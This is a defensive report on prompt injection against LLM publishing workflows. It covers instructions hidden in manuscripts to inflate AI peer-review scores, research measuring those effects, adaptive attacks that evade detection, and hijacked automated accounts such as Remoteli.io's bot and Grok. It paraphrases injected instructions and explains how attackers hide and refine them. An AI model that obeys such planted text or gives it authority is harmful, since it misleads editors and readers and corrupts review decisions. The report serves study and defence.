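# Defending LLM publishing workflows against prompt injection and manipulation by outsiders

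## How text from outsiders can steer a publishing system

Prompt injection occurs when a large language model (LLM) follows instructions in text that it should only be processing. For example, someone asks the model to summarise or assess a document, and the output follows an instruction in the document instead of the request. Publishers are exposed to this because journals, conferences and newsrooms now pass manuscripts, press releases, comments and readers' questions to LLMs that screen, review, summarise, draft and in some cases post. The outsiders who write this material have no authority over the publisher's software, but their words go into the same model as the publisher's own instructions.

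### One sequence of tokens

An LLM takes text and computes a likely continuation, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, represented as a number. An LLM application is conventional software that gathers text from several sources, sends it to the model and uses the answer. The organisation that runs the application, called the operator, writes standing instructions. A user, such as an editor, adds a request, and the software then attaches the document that the request concerns.

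In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) explain that most applications append the data *d* to their prompt *p*, so the model *F* returns *F*(*p*‖*d*). In a summarising tool, *p* asks for a concise summary of the passage below, and *d* is the passage. If the passage contains an instruction of its own, the model receives two instructions in one string, and the output may follow either. Developers sometimes put quotation marks or other delimiters around *d*, but these are tokens too. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts on the subject, writes that any difference between instructions and input ends up flattened into one list of integers.

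Current chat models use labels, known as role tags, to mark whether a passage comes from the operator, the user, the model itself or an outside tool such as a web search. Developers train the models to give these roles different degrees of authority, so that a model can use information from a retrieved page without obeying instructions in it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well models keep these roles separate internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a small classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then placed text that read like a user's message under the tag for tool output. In three of the models, the classifier still put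 the probability of "user" at 79 to 88 per cent and that of "tool" at only 9 to 18 per cent, because the models registered the source of a passage largely by its style.

A classifier of this sort shows that a signal is present in a model, but the model may not act on it. Ye and colleagues found stronger evidence by linking the signal to behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an LLM agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. But the classifiers need access to a model's internals, so the measurement does not extend directly to closed commercial models.

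In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to disregard the request and print a joke, and the model printed the joke. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" for this problem. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) compared it to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed-in values to the database separately. Willison at first hoped for an equivalent defense for language models, but by April 2023 he thought this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

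In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C goes further and calls the analogy with SQL injection dangerous. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a developer can keep them separate. An LLM only predicts the next token, so it has no such difference to enforce. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's text, or mark the document as data, but the model still has no built-in boundary between the two. He expects that such measures can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, but thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever eliminate prompt injection. The evidence on whether training can make up for the missing boundary in practice has shifted during 2026.

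### Direct and indirect injection, jailbreaking and false content

Goodside's examples were direct injections, in which the person using the system types the instruction. A reader can do the same to a publisher's chatbot, and strangers did it to a recruitment firm's automated Twitter account within days of Willison's post. In an indirect injection, the instruction is inside a document, page or message that the system reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced this form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. Greshake and colleagues showed that someone with no access to an application could affect other people's sessions by placing text where the application would later retrieve it. Their targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose browser sidebar could read the page that a user had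 open. Instructions on the page took effect even when the user could not see them.

Indirect injection matters most for publishers, since most outside text reaches them as files. An editor opens an author's file in good faith and asks the assistant for a summary, without the author ever dealing with the assistant directly. David C describes a close parallel in recruitment, where a firm's system scores CVs and one candidate has used hidden text to ask for approval. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw that an injected model could misstate a document when summarising it, leave out particular sources or facts, or insert advertising, and that readers who consider the model impartial might not check. Their worked demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible, but not how often they succeed.

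Many people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for example to give instructions for making a drug. His test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is that an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. Usage still varies in borderline cases, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection if the user's message imitates text of higher authority. The distinction matters a great deal to editors because someone who plants a request for a favourable review is asking for nothing harmful in itself, since models routinely write favourable reviews. Jacob and colleagues point out that an injection need not violate a model's safety training, so training a model to refuse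 dangerous requests gives no assurance that it will ignore a planted request like this one.

False content differs from an injection, which changes the task the model performs. If an author invents data and the assistant summarises the paper accurately, the summary will mislead the editor even though the assistant has done what the editor asked. The fabrication would have misled a human reader in the same way, and the remedy is peer review and fact-checking. Promotional language falls between the two, and there is no clear line between it and ordinary academic salesmanship. A manuscript that describes its own results as groundbreaking contains no command, but the description may still raise its score.

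Text can steer a publishing system deliberately or by accident. An author might add a line in white type on a white page, asking any AI system that reads the paper to recommend acceptance. Deliberate manipulation of this kind came to light in manuscripts in July 2025. By contrast, an education researcher might submit a study of essay marking with an appendix that reprints the directions given to human markers, including one to award full marks to any text that states its aim clearly. An AI assistant scoring the manuscript may apply those directions to the manuscript itself, although nobody intended this and the appendix belongs in the paper. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that retrieved data could trigger unwanted behaviour by accident. A safeguard that screens for malice will miss such cases, but deleting every imperative sentence will damage legitimate papers.

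### An editorial assistant and its inputs

Suppose a journal also runs a public news page. Its LLM editorial assistant reads each submission, summarises it for the editor, scores it and recommends a decision. The assistant also drafts a short post about each accepted paper and can write to the content system, the software that stores articles and publishes them on the website.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes an LLM that takes one input and returns one output from an agent, which keeps information between sessions and operates other software. A manipulated summary does harm only if somebody believes it, but a manipulated agent can act before anybody has read anything. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool that the model can use. For this journal, that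 means assuming that an author has permission to publish.

| Input | Who controls the words | Output it could most directly change |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The operator | All outputs, as intended |
| Request for a summary or assessment | The editor | Summary, score and recommendation, as intended |
| Manuscript, including figures, references and appendices | The author | Score, recommendation, summary |
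| Title, abstract, keywords and cover letter | The author | Summary, and the post that reuses them |
| Supplementary files | The author | Score, summary |
| Linked web pages | Whoever runs the page, who may alter it after submission | Score, summary |
| Referees' reports | The referees | Recommendation |
| Comments and questions on the news page | Any reader | Replies, later posts |
| The assistant's stored notes and summaries | Nominally the operator, but outsiders' text shaped them | Post, release |

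The right-hand column gives only the shortest of the possible routes. For example, if the software puts a referee's report and a manuscript into the same prompt, an instruction in either can affect everything the model writes in response, including commands to the content system.

The stored notes deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because they look like internal material. Willison (2026) described a finding by Håkon Måløy about Microsoft's Copilot in Word. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot alter the text a user was drafting and copy the instructions into it. The new document could then pass them on, even after the original was gone. Microsoft had 144 days' notice before publication but had no mitigation that covered the whole class of attack. At the journal, a line in a manuscript could similarly be copied into the summary and then into the draft post,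 reaching the release step in a file that no outsider submitted.

### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model follows the planted instruction. If 200 test manuscripts contain an instruction to recommend acceptance and the assistant recommends acceptance for 30, the apparent rate is 15 per cent. The assistant might have recommended some of those 30 anyway, so a careful tester also runs the same manuscripts without the instruction and compares the results.

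A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At *q* = 2 per cent, fifty attempts give about a 64 per cent chance. A reader who can question a chatbot many times is therefore much better placed to exploit a low success rate than an author who may submit a paper only once.

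A detector labels text as containing an injection or not, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 50 of 10,000 submissions contain an injection. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent flags about 100 harmless papers, so even if it catches all 50 attacks, two of every three flags are wrong. At 0.1 per cent it flags only about 10 harmless papers, but a detector set this strictly misses more attacks. On their own benchmark, Jacob and colleagues found that their detector caught 65.3 per cent of attacks at that rate, while PromptGuard, a prominent earlier detector, caught 9.4 per cent. Their data came from chatbot conversations and general instruction-following tasks, and the rates could differ for scholarly manuscripts.

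Both measures depend on the attacks in the test. Most evaluations use a fixed set that the testers collected before they saw the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design or adjust the attack, typically by trial and error. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) compared the two kinds of attack on twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaking. According to Willison, fixed attacks succeeded between 0 and 62 per cent of the time, depending on the defence, and automated adaptive attacks between 71 and 100 per cent. Several defences that had stopped every fixed attack failed at least 80 per cent of the time against adaptive ones. The 500 human participants in a competition defeated all the defences.

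The gap arises because a fixed test samples only one pool of attacks. If 720 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate would be below roughly 0.4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but only for attacks drawn from that pool. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks outside it. A defence may also have learned to recognise attacks from the pool. Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar patterns, a skill that does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

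More recent results are better for defenders. In June 2026 Willison reported on a public challenge in which some 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret, and all of them failed. He concluded that the developers' training seems to make these attacks much harder, but that 6,000 failures don't guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker. In August Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in Claude Code, its programming agent, with an automatic check on the agent's actions switched on. By the end of the month the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on the same feature that, by his own account, worked 80 per cent of the time. The model ran harmful code from files it had downloaded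 but never obeyed a planted instruction, so this was not a classic injection.

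## Instructions hidden in manuscripts and their effect on AI reviews

In July 2025 the business newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, reports that there were seventeen such papers. *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, a report in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, adds that the authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea, China, Singapore and the United States, and that most of the work was in computer science. The authors had used white or microscopic type to hide the instructions.

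One author told Nikkei that the prompt was inappropriate and withdrew his paper, while another defended the practice as a measure against "lazy reviewers" who should not be using AI at all. According to The Decoder, a manuscript that researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, had submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) was removed on 3 July. Search Engine Journal reports that other authors replaced their preprint with a clean version and noted only that they had corrected improper content.

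### Lin's four types and the honeypot defence

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv on 7 July for phrases typical of hidden prompts. He found 18 manuscripts and sorted their prompts into four types. Ten manuscripts contained only an instruction to write a positive review, in some cases without mentioning anything negative. Three contained instructions addressed to a language model to recommend acceptance because of the paper's contributions, rigour and novelty. Two combined these requests. The last three contained an outline of the whole review, with the strengths to praise, trivial weaknesses to mention and the enthusiastic tone to adopt.

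Seven of the ten prompts of the first type consisted of the same two sentences, which Lin takes as a sign that authors were copying from one another. Superinteressante traces the practice to a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested that such a prompt might protect authors from a harsh AI review.

Authors who defended the prompts called them honeypots, traps that expose reviewers who break a ban on AI. Lin replies that a real trap would contain a neutral or plainly absurd instruction, such as to review some other paper, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. The prompts he found all favoured the author. Such prompts are also impractical as traps because a review written in response to a request for praise looks much like any other favourable review, so the author would learn nothing about who wrote it. An author also can't assume that a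 reviewer who uses an LLM is breaking a rule. Heise online's *Give only positive reviews* points out that Springer Nature allows AI in parts of the review process, while Elsevier does not.

None of this proves what a given author intended, and some may have copied the text without much thought. In July 2025, the abstract of *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* called the practice a new form of research misconduct. The version published in *Communications of the ACM* a year later calls it a "questionable research practice", a milder category that Lin prefers because it describes the conduct without assuming a motive.

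### Hidden prompts in journal papers

In July 2025 Lin found no hidden prompts on four other preprint servers (SSRN, PsyArXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv) or in published, peer-reviewed papers. He suspected that the absence was partly an illusion, because an author could include a prompt in the version sent for review and delete it before publication. Two cases reported in November 2026 are relevant to that suspicion.

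Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who looks for problems in the scientific literature, searched Google Scholar for injection prompts out of curiosity and found one in an SSRN preprint. A tiny text box in one of the figures, in the same colour as the graph, contained an instruction to give the paper a balanced but ultimately good review. The journal version has no such box. The authors may have removed it, but it would also have disappeared if the publisher redrew the figure.

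In the second case, neither the referees nor the journal's staff removed the prompt before publication. The paper, by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China, appeared in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal. Its data availability statement contained an instruction, in tiny white text, to give an immediate positive review with no negative points. Readers noticed it, and their complaints spread on LinkedIn. Times Higher Education reports that Taylor & Francis retracted the article on 19 November 2026 for a breach of its editorial policies, and that the corresponding author agreed. The authors had confirmed that they added the prompt to the revised manuscript, which suggests that they had a further round of review in mind.

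In neither case is it known whether an LLM ever read the manuscript, let alone whether the prompt influenced a decision.

### Why there is no prevalence rate

The eighteen manuscripts found on arXiv and the handful found later do not show how common the practice is. Lin calls his figure a lower bound, not an estimate of incidence. His searches could find only public files containing phrases he already knew, and the submissions that matter most to a journal are confidential. To measure the rate, somebody would have to scan every submission to a venue for all hidden text and report how many files they scanned.

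A study of 196,682 real résumés by Mohan Zhang and co-authors, described in Search Engine Journal, found hidden injections in roughly 1 per cent of them (1.19 per cent in one dataset and 0.91 per cent in the other). More than 90 per cent of these résumés contained no explicit instruction, only blocks of invisible text dense with keywords. These figures cannot be applied to scholarly manuscripts, since job applicants face different software and incentives. But if authors have adopted the same tactic, a search for commands would miss most cases.

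Counting the prompts that authors hide has also become harder, because conference organisers now hide prompts themselves to catch reviewers who use LLMs. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who refereed for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2026, at first rejected a paper because he believed its authors had planted the hidden text. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026). Anyone who scans manuscripts from such a conference first has to establish who planted the prompts.

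### How far a hidden prompt moves the score

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, tested real prompts from the arXiv manuscripts. They chose 100 of the more than 20,000 submissions to ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, at random and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5 review them. The models used the conference's criteria and gave an overall score of up to 10. The researchers copied one prompt of each of the four types verbatim and placed it in small white letters at the foot of the last page. Conventional software extracted the text of each PDF, so all three models received the same words. Each model reviewed each version of a paper three times.

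| Hidden prompt (manuscripts found by Lin) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
| Positive review (10) | 6.92 | 7.73 | 5.78 |
| Recommend acceptance (3) | 7.07 | 7.99 | 6.55 |
| Both requests (2) | 8.94 | 9.86 | 5.93 |
| Outline of the whole review (3) | 7.71 | 8.45 | 6.97 |

The prompt that most authors used had very little effect, leaving the mean scores of Gemini and GPT-5 almost unchanged and raising DeepSeek's by 0.67 points. The rarest type, which combined the two requests, raised Gemini's mean from 7.03 to 8.94 and DeepSeek's from 7.06 to 9.86. It hardly affected GPT-5, but the detailed outline raised that model's mean from 5.73 to 6.97. (The paper's text gives this gain as 1.60 at one point, but the reported scores differ by 1.24.) A gain of that size matters on the ICLR scale, where 5 means just below the acceptance threshold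 and 6 means just above it.

Human referees had given the same papers a mean score of 5.12. Gemini and DeepSeek scored them higher even without a hidden prompt, which left less room on the 10-point scale for a hidden prompt to raise their scores.

GPT-5 treated planted text differently in two of its reviews. In one, its reasoning before the answer described the demand for a positive review as untrustworthy and dismissed it, and the paper received a 5. In the other, the hidden text recommended acceptance more politely. The reasoning attributed this wish to the user, and the paper received an 8, after averaging 5 without the prompt. The second case resembles the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured inside models, although two examples are too few to tell how often it is the cause.

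Zhou and colleagues also had a model improve the prompts. It received the current prompt and the resulting review, then wrote a stronger version. This was repeated until the score reached 10, for at most three rounds. When the process started from the combined prompt, the reported mean scores were 9.84 for Gemini, 10.00 for DeepSeek and 6.99 for GPT-5.

These figures overstate the score a single review would give, because the researchers recorded each paper's highest score across the rounds. The models' scores varied from run to run, so taking the highest raises the average even if the prompt never improves. For example, if a paper has an even chance of a 5 or an 8 each time a model reviews it, its average score is 6.5, but the highest of three reviews averages about 7.6.

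A further test avoids most of this problem. The researchers tried the best prompt refined against one model on a different model, with a single review per paper. This is also closer to real use, since an author seldom knows which model a referee will use. Prompts refined against GPT-5 produced mean scores of 9.12 on Gemini and 9.78 on DeepSeek. Prompts refined against Gemini produced means of 6.77 on GPT-5 and only 5.88 on DeepSeek. The refined prompts carried over between models, but much less well to the model that had been hardest to influence.

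### A detection step and an attack adapted to it

Zhou and colleagues tried a defence that needs no extra software. They told the reviewing model to search the paper for text meant to influence the review, and to copy out whatever it found before giving a score. They also gave the model examples of typical phrases and warned it not to follow them. They tested this defence only with DeepSeek, against the strongest refined prompts.

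The model reported an attack in 99 of 100 papers and reproduced the full hidden prompt in 91. The mean score fell from 10.00 to 7.27, not significantly different from the 7.06 for papers without a hidden prompt. However, 25 papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their normal level, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below it, perhaps because the model overcorrected. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs. But editors decide on papers individually, so these errors matter even though they cancel out in the average.

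The researchers then adapted the attack by telling a model that the reviewer could detect planted instructions and asking it to write a prompt for each paper that would escape notice. The reviewer detected the attack in 24 papers, down from 99. The mean score rose to 8.11, and 30 papers gained more than 1.5 points. The reviewer reported no attack in 25 of these, and nine of the 25 received a perfect 10. In the other five, the reviewer noticed the attack but inflated the score anyway.

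Avoiding detection also made the attack less effective. About a third of the 76 hidden prompts that escaped notice produced a large gain, whereas the same model had given every paper a 10 under the openly worded prompts. The attacker in this test made only one attempt per paper and received no feedback, so a more persistent one might do better. The detection step therefore works well against authors who copy a known prompt, as nearly all of those on arXiv seem to have done, but poorly against anyone who expects it. Zhou and colleagues give no false positive rate, which a journal would need before using the step on every submission.

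### How often chatbots follow the instruction

Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, tested whether chatbots follow instructions hidden in manuscripts. Their preprint reports 5,600 runs on ChatGPT and Gemini, using NeurIPS and ICLR papers published before November 2022, when chatbots were not yet in wide use. ChatGPT followed the instruction in 78 per cent of cases and Gemini in 86 per cent. Instructions near the start of the document had more influence than later ones.

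A larger version appeared in the journal *Scientometrics* in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, it used 100 papers, the same two chatbots, five families of prompts, three positions in the document and five repetitions, producing 42,000 outputs. That total would fit 14 prompts spread across the five families. Some prompts steered the review up or down, as a dishonest author or a saboteur might. Others, meant for organisers, made the chatbot refuse the task, insert an invisible watermark in the review or send the referee to an outside web page. Positive steering, refusal and redirection each succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time on both systems. The watermark succeeded in 94.27 per cent of cases on ChatGPT and 88.17 per cent on Gemini.

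The rise from 78 and 86 per cent to more than 98 does not establish a sharp increase in vulnerability, because the preprint averages over all its strategies, whereas the later figures are for individual families. Averaging probably does not explain the whole difference. If the five families carried equal weight, the remaining one would have had to fail almost every time on ChatGPT to bring the later average down to 78 per cent. The prompts probably changed between the two versions, or the companies updated the chatbots, or both.

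The figures show that hidden text reaches these chatbots and that they usually act on it. But the chatbots might have praised some of the papers anyway, so the 98 per cent success rate does not show how many recommendations changed from rejection to acceptance, or mean that 98 per cent of weak papers would get in.

### Studies with weaker or opposite effects

Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, found much smaller effects. They took 400 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2024, half accepted and half rejected, and put a hidden request for strong acceptance on every page. The mean score on ICLR papers rose from 5.54 to 5.86 with GPT-4o mini and from 4.37 to 4.82 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it went from 4.48 to 4.49 on ICLR papers and fell from 4.89 to 4.79 on NeurIPS papers, but neither change was statistically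 significant.

The claim that a hidden prompt can backfire comes from the same paper. After the injection, GPT-4o mini gave one ICLR paper a score of 1, and its review listed the planted prompt as the reason for the penalty. This single documented review shows that an author who hides a prompt takes some risk, but a journal cannot count on models to impose such a penalty.

In another part of the experiment, the referee asked the model to recommend rejection. All three models gave lower scores, and the author's hidden request then made no significant difference to the scores from either Gemini model. It still raised GPT-4o mini's scores on ICLR papers from 4.03 to 4.54. Lin reports a similar result from a small test, in which hidden prompts had no effect once he had asked the model for critical comments. Requesting a critical review may give an editor some protection, but it also makes the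 scores too low for every paper.

Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, tested the reverse attack, using hidden text that told the model to reject the paper and give it a low score. They used 484 papers accepted at ICML, wrote the instruction in English and machine-translated it into Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. Scores fell by an average of 6.16 points with the English text, 5.20 with the Japanese and 4.20 with the Chinese. The Arabic text changed scores by an average of only 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant.

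A drop of six points is far larger than any rise in the other experiments, but the test favoured the attack in several ways. The model was a version of Llama 3 that ran on a laptop. It read only the first 6,000 characters of each paper, with the instruction at the foot of the first page, and had to return only a score and a decision. Accepted papers also start with high scores, which leaves more room for a drop. Authors have no reason to sabotage their own papers, so the experiment is better evidence of how much control hidden text can have over a small model than of what a journal should expect.

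### Models released in 2026

Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of newer ones. It compared twelve models, four of them released between March and May 2026, on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. The researchers used a doctored font so that the software read an instruction to write only a positive review where the page showed a copyright notice. For each model, they took the papers it had scored below 8 without the instruction and counted how many scores rose with it and how many reached 8 or more. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three conferences for seven of the models.

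| Model and release date | Score rose (%) | Score reached 8 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 26–96 | 26–94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | 9–13 | 0–8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 73–74 | 63–69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, March 2026 | 36–78 | 25–68 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 7–13 | 0–5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 8–22 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, May 2026 | 74–79 | 63–71 |

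The newest model in the test was among the easiest to steer, while three models from OpenAI and Anthropic largely resisted. The right-hand column somewhat exaggerates the contrast. GPT-5.4 initially scored nearly all papers below 8, many of them presumably well below. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored only 14 to 48 per cent below 8, so those papers may have needed only a small increase to reach 8. But the difference is almost as large in the middle column, which counts any increase.

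Li and colleagues also report that the instruction made the written criticism milder, even where the score stayed the same. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the review listed fewer weaknesses for about 39 per cent of papers. This evidence is weaker, because they counted the reviews with fewer criticisms but not those with more. The number of weaknesses listed varies with even slight changes to the input, so a similar share of reviews could have listed more.

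The test used one planted instruction and no defences, and GPT-5.4 was the only large flagship model among the four 2026 models. The test therefore does not show how well GPT-5.4 would resist prompts that someone had refined against it.

### Reasons for the spread

The effect of hidden instructions depends a good deal on the model. They affected GPT-5 and its successors less than the Gemini and DeepSeek models in both studies that included them. But resistance does not simply increase with each release. Gemini 2.0 Flash ignored the hidden request in the experiment by Bonifazi and colleagues, while hidden instructions succeeded against three later Flash models in about three quarters of cases in the study by Li and colleagues. The two teams used different prompts and review instructions, so this need not mean that Google's models became less resistant.

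The hidden text also has to reach the model. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), Keuper found that very simple injections could dominate a review. He also found that they fail if the software turns each page into an image first, because the model then cannot see white text on a white page. He expects slightly more elaborate attacks to get round this. Software may also discard the text by accident. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a review system that usually cuts off a paper's conclusion because its model has a limit on input length. The researchers had hidden their instruction in the conclusion, so they had to add it directly to the system's input to test it. A low success rate may therefore reflect how the file was processed and not how the model treats instructions. A journal that replaces its text extraction software could then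 lose this protection without noticing. Bonifazi and colleagues gave their models PDF files and do not report checking that the white text reached them, so missing text could explain the result with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

*IntraGuard* (2026), a study of prompts that conferences plant, argues that planted text is more easily diluted in a long academic paper than in a short document such as a résumé. This is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues found that their attacks worked on papers of every length in their sample, where most papers ran from 11 to 26 pages.

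Results also differ on where in a paper a hidden instruction works best. Torrielli and colleagues found that early instructions had a stronger effect. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same score from Gemini 2.5 Pro, between 8.90 and 8.97, whether the instruction was at the beginning, middle or end. Li and colleagues tried four positions with Gemini 3 Flash and had the most success at the end, where 91 per cent of scores rose, compared with 73 per cent at the top and 58 per cent in the middle. A check that covers only the first or last page would therefore miss instructions in places where they work on one model or another. Repeating the instruction did not clearly make it more effective.

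The wording of a hidden instruction made more difference than its position. Five short instructions tested on Gemini 3 Flash raised the scores of between 37 and 100 per cent of papers, depending on the instruction. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) distinguishes nine styles of planted request, many of which do not look like commands. The most common prompt on arXiv was weak against GPT-5, but a weak result from one wording does not show that a model is safe.

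The language of a hidden prompt can also affect whether it works. Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Arabic instruction failed because developers train models to follow instructions mainly in English. Translation or the extraction of right-to-left text might also have garbled it, but they do not report checking for this. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google report on a different task (getting an assistant to leak a passport number), describes a similar but weaker effect. Translation into German, Spanish, French or Chinese lowered the success rate for 74 per cent of the planted instructions. Some of the weaker instructions became more effective, most of all in Chinese, so a journal should not limit its screening to English.

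Finally, the studies define success differently. For the Arabic prompt alone, Theocharopoulos and colleagues report a success rate of 37 per cent if any changed outcome counts and 20 per cent if only harsher decisions count, while the effect on the average score is nearly zero. The 37 per cent includes papers that did better when the hidden instruction was to reject them, an improvement the instruction is very unlikely to have caused.

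A hidden prompt can also appear to work when the paper would have received a favourable review anyway. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu, Salviati and colleagues tried one of the real arXiv prompts on GPT-4o and got a very favourable review, but they also got one without the prompt. The model did not follow the prompt's instruction to leave out negative points. A prompt's effect can also be hidden if the chosen papers already score well. For *Beyond Imitation*, the researchers collected rejected ICLR papers from arXiv and found that they already scored above the borderline for acceptance, probably because the authors had improved them after the conference's reviews.

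A model that resists hidden commands can still be influenced by visible text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) used software to rephrase paper abstracts without changing their scientific content or hiding any text. Scores rose by 1.31 points on Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 on GPT-5.4 Mini, and each paper took about five minutes and a dollar. Li and colleagues could not get GPT-5.4 Mini to give any paper a score of 8 with a hidden instruction. A scan for invisible text would find nothing in Gal's manuscripts, and an editor who compared the original and rephrased abstracts would see what looks like ordinary editing.

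## News summaries, automated posts and reader chatbots

A journal editor normally sees an AI review before it affects a decision. With some news and social media tools, no one checks the model's text before a program emails it as a summary, posts it as a reply or sends it to a reader as an answer. Outsiders can reach these systems through tips, press releases, web pages or comments that a newsroom tool reads, public messages that an automated account answers, or questions they ask a publisher's chatbot. The two best-known failures both involved automated accounts.

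### Automated accounts

On 15 September 2022 the job site Remoteli.io released a Twitter bot built on GPT-3. Willison recorded at the time that the bot replied to any tweet that mentioned "remote work". Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) describes its usual replies as generic statements about the advantages of working remotely.

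Twitter users soon found that a tweet could replace the operator's instruction. They made the bot repeat nonsense. In one exchange that Willison preserved, it announced that "we will overthrow the president" if he did not support remote work. Users also got it to reveal its original instruction, which according to The Decoder was to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work and in the "we" form. The bot shut down after hundreds of people tried the trick.

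Willison told Ars Technica that the damage from such an attack depends on who sees the output. If only the person who typed the instruction sees it, the worst result is probably an embarrassing screenshot. Remoteli.io's bot, however, posted its replies publicly under the company's name.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a much larger account on the social network X, where it replies publicly when a user types "@grok" in a post. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised in a thread on X and traced the fault to the instructions it had given Grok. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the thread, and a personal website has the full text under the title *groks instructies*.

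According to xAI, an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's usual ones. The company switched Grok off on X at about 3.13 pm the next day, and says the fault lasted 16 hours. To find the cause, its engineers ran ablations, tests in which they removed or changed parts of the instructions. They blamed three lines. The first was an instruction to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply like a human, be engaging and avoid repeating what the post already contained.

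xAI concluded that these lines made Grok give earlier posts in a thread priority over its other rules. If users had written hate speech, Grok's reply reinforced it. This is inadvertent manipulation in the sense that the posts steered the output without containing any command, although some users probably joined in on purpose, since xAI cites "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching Grok off.

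The two lines about tone and engagement would look harmless in the instructions for any publisher's social media account, but an operator that asks for replies in the tone of a conversation gives everyone in it some influence over the account. A filter for planted commands would find none in an extremist post that only sets the tone. Another added line barred Grok from providing links or citations, which made its claims harder for readers to check.

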